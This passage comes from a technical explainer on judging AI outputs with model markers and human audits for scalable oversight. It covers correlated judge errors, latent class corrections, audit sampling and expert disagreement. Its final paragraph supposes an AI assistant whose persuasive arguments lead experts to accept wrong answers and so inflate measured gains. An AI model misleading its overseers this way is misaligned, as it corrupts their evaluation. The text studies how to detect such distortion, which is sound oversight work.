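Another option is to measure error rates separately by answer length or style and apply the matching rates to each answer, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated agent logs into 48 types by length, kind of task and tool use. With 600 labels, the types that had at least five successes and five failures covered only 21% of the target agent's logs. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. A random check of 12% of the target's own logs reduced the error to about 2 points.

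### Repeated verdicts and panels of models

Model verdicts are cheap, so an experimenter may hope to use many of them in place of expert judgments. The easiest way to get many is to ask one model for ten verdicts on the same answer. A latent class model can then estimate the error rates without gold labels. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this on equivalence judgments. Seven openly available models judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference, ten times per answer, with three different prompts. People had already labeled every answer.

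A model that makes a mistake tends to repeat it. If two verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of ρ, then N verdicts carry the information of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. A thousand verdicts would be worth less than 2, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

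In an ordinary latent class model, the repetition counts as evidence of accuracy. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the rate measured from human labels.

Zhang and Martinez's remedy is a beta-binomial latent class model. It gives each answer its own probability of acceptance instead of one probability for all correct answers and another for all incorrect ones. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose average is the marker's sensitivity for correct answers and its false acceptance rate for incorrect ones. If k is the number of acceptances out of N, the model is

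k ~ (1 − p) × BetaBin(N, fs, (1 − f)s) + p × BetaBin(N, hs, (1 − h)s),

where f is the false acceptance rate, h is the sensitivity and s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. A high ρ makes s small, which pushes each answer's probability of acceptance towards 0 or 1. The model can then explain ten acceptances in a row as one mistake repeated ten times. With an unknown ρ it needs at least five verdicts per answer.

On the balanced set, the new model's 95% intervals for the share of correct answers and the false acceptance rate contained the human-label values 90% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the model still depends on the shape of the beta distribution and on J being well above zero. If ρ is close to 1, the ten verdicts provide little more information than one, and no model can separate the marker's errors from the overseer's. Also, "correct" here means only that an answer agrees with the reference.

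Different models make overlapping mistakes, though these should be more varied than the mistakes of one model asked repeatedly. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the same formula the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently at the same rates, with allowance for the difficulty of each pair, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

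When all nine models agreed on a pair, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the models by accuracy, or with Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. The models were choosing from fixed categories. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

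Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models that had to choose the better of two answers. Five small open models, each with two prompts, made ten markers with an average error correlation of 0.21, which were together worth about 3.5 independent markers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91% to 93% accurate on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were together worth 1.41 independent markers.

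Adding small models to a group of six frontier models raised the effective number of markers from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right less often than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%). The effective number describes how much the votes overlap, so a panel with less overlap can still contain worse markers.

### Random audits

Ameur and colleagues compared a panel with an audit in a simulation. In the panel, three markers judged each item, and a latent class model estimated the share of successes without gold labels. The estimate's average error was 0.0085 when the markers' errors were independent, and rose to 0.0343 as they became more dependent. An audit in which people checked a random 10% of the items had an average error between 0.0062 and 0.0096 at every level of dependence.

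An audit's error depends on how many answers are checked, not on what percentage. In the worked example, a 200-answer audit with PPI++ has an average error of about 0.02, which is worse than the unlabeled panel at its best. Reducing the error to 0.008 would take about 1,300 checked answers, with proportionally more unchecked ones. But collecting more answers does reduce an audit's error, while it doesn't reduce the bias from markers' shared mistakes.

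In the simulation, the researchers also knew how dependent the markers were. In a real experiment, they could assume a limit on the dependence and calculate a range of possible accuracies from it, but they couldn't learn that limit from the markers' verdicts. In one simulated case where the true rate was 0.525, assuming independence gave 0.502, and allowing for the actual dependence gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes markers share.

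Ameur and colleagues' audit uses a more general relative of prediction-powered inference. A statistical model predicts the probability that each answer is correct from the marker's verdict and features such as length. For a checked answer, the experimenter adds

(expert's verdict − prediction) / probability that the answer was chosen for checking.

Suppose the marker predicts a score of 0.7 for an answer, the answer has a one-in-ten chance of being selected for expert checking, and the expert finds it wrong. The answer then counts as 0.7 + (0 − 0.7)/0.1 = −6.3. This value makes no sense as a score for one answer, but it also represents nine similar answers that nobody checked. The average over all answers is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, because the experimenter controls the selection. The method therefore needs no assumption about how the marker errs.

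Experts can check doubtful answers more often than others, as long as the experimenter records each answer's chance of being selected and never sets it to zero. The benefit may be small. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation, the ideal allocation reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with a plain random sample.

An experimenter who uses ordinary 95% intervals has to fix the number of checks in advance. The intervals don't allow for looking after each check and stopping once the result favors one side, which might otherwise save checks. In 200 simulated audits of up to 3,000 items, they contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of audits. A confidence sequence, a type of interval that remains valid under repeated looks, did so in 99.5%, though it was wider.

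### What if the experts only share a convention?

So far the experts' verdicts have counted as true, but for open-ended answers experts usually judge whether an answer is equivalent to a reference or meets a set criterion. If the experts in an audit only compare answers with the reference, the corrected score will settle at the share of answers equivalent to it (65.4% in the worked example on matching) instead of the share that are correct (80%). A larger audit will make the estimate more precise but won't remove this error.

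Lee and colleagues define an overseer's true accuracy as the share of answers that people judge correct, and assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. The correction therefore estimates the share of answers the experts would have judged correct if they had marked all of them.

Experts may not have one shared opinion to estimate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for cases where more than one verdict is defensible. It separates three reasons raters differ: they interpret the task differently, they make careless mistakes, or they consider both verdicts reasonable and have to pick one.

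To see why the last reason matters, suppose 100 experts judge whether "a heart attack" matches the reference "a heart attack caused by a blocked artery". Thirty think that only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think that only "no" is, and 50 would accept either. If four in five of the undecided experts pick "yes", the vote is 70 to 30 in favor. If one in five does, it is 60 to 40 against. The gold label changes even though the experts' views of the answer are the same in both cases.

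Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't reveal how many raters would have accepted either verdict. They propose letting raters select every verdict they find reasonable, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. In a test with five commercial models that rated whether online comments were toxic, the usual way of validating markers selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. Toxicity is more open to dispute than whether two diagnoses match, so the effect could be smaller for equivalence judgments. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it uses a single human rating per item as its gold label.

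An experimenter can apply the idea by having experts sort answers into correct, incorrect and defensible either way. If experts call 54% of the unaided overseers' answers correct and 12% defensible, the overseers' accuracy is between 54% and 66%, depending on how many defensible answers count as correct. If the assisted overseers' range is 68% to 76%, assistance helped however the defensible answers are counted.

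A reasonable reply to this objection is that an experiment may need only an agreed convention. Sandwiching tests whether non-experts with AI assistance can produce work that experts would accept, and the corrected score estimates that acceptance. The convention can be strict or lenient, as long as it is fixed in advance and applied equally to both groups. An experiment that compares two kinds of assistance on medical questions doesn't have to define a perfect medical answer.

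The reply fails if assistance changes how the experts judge answers. Suppose both groups are 60% accurate and experts accept 95% of correct answers from either. They accept 10% of the unaided group's wrong answers but 25% of the assisted group's, because the AI system's arguments are persuasive. The experts then accept 61% of the unaided group's answers and 67% of the assisted group's. No amount of calibration against these experts can remove this false gain of six points. An experimenter can look for it by adding answers with planted errors to the experts' sample, some in each group's style, and comparing the experts' acceptance rates for the two styles.
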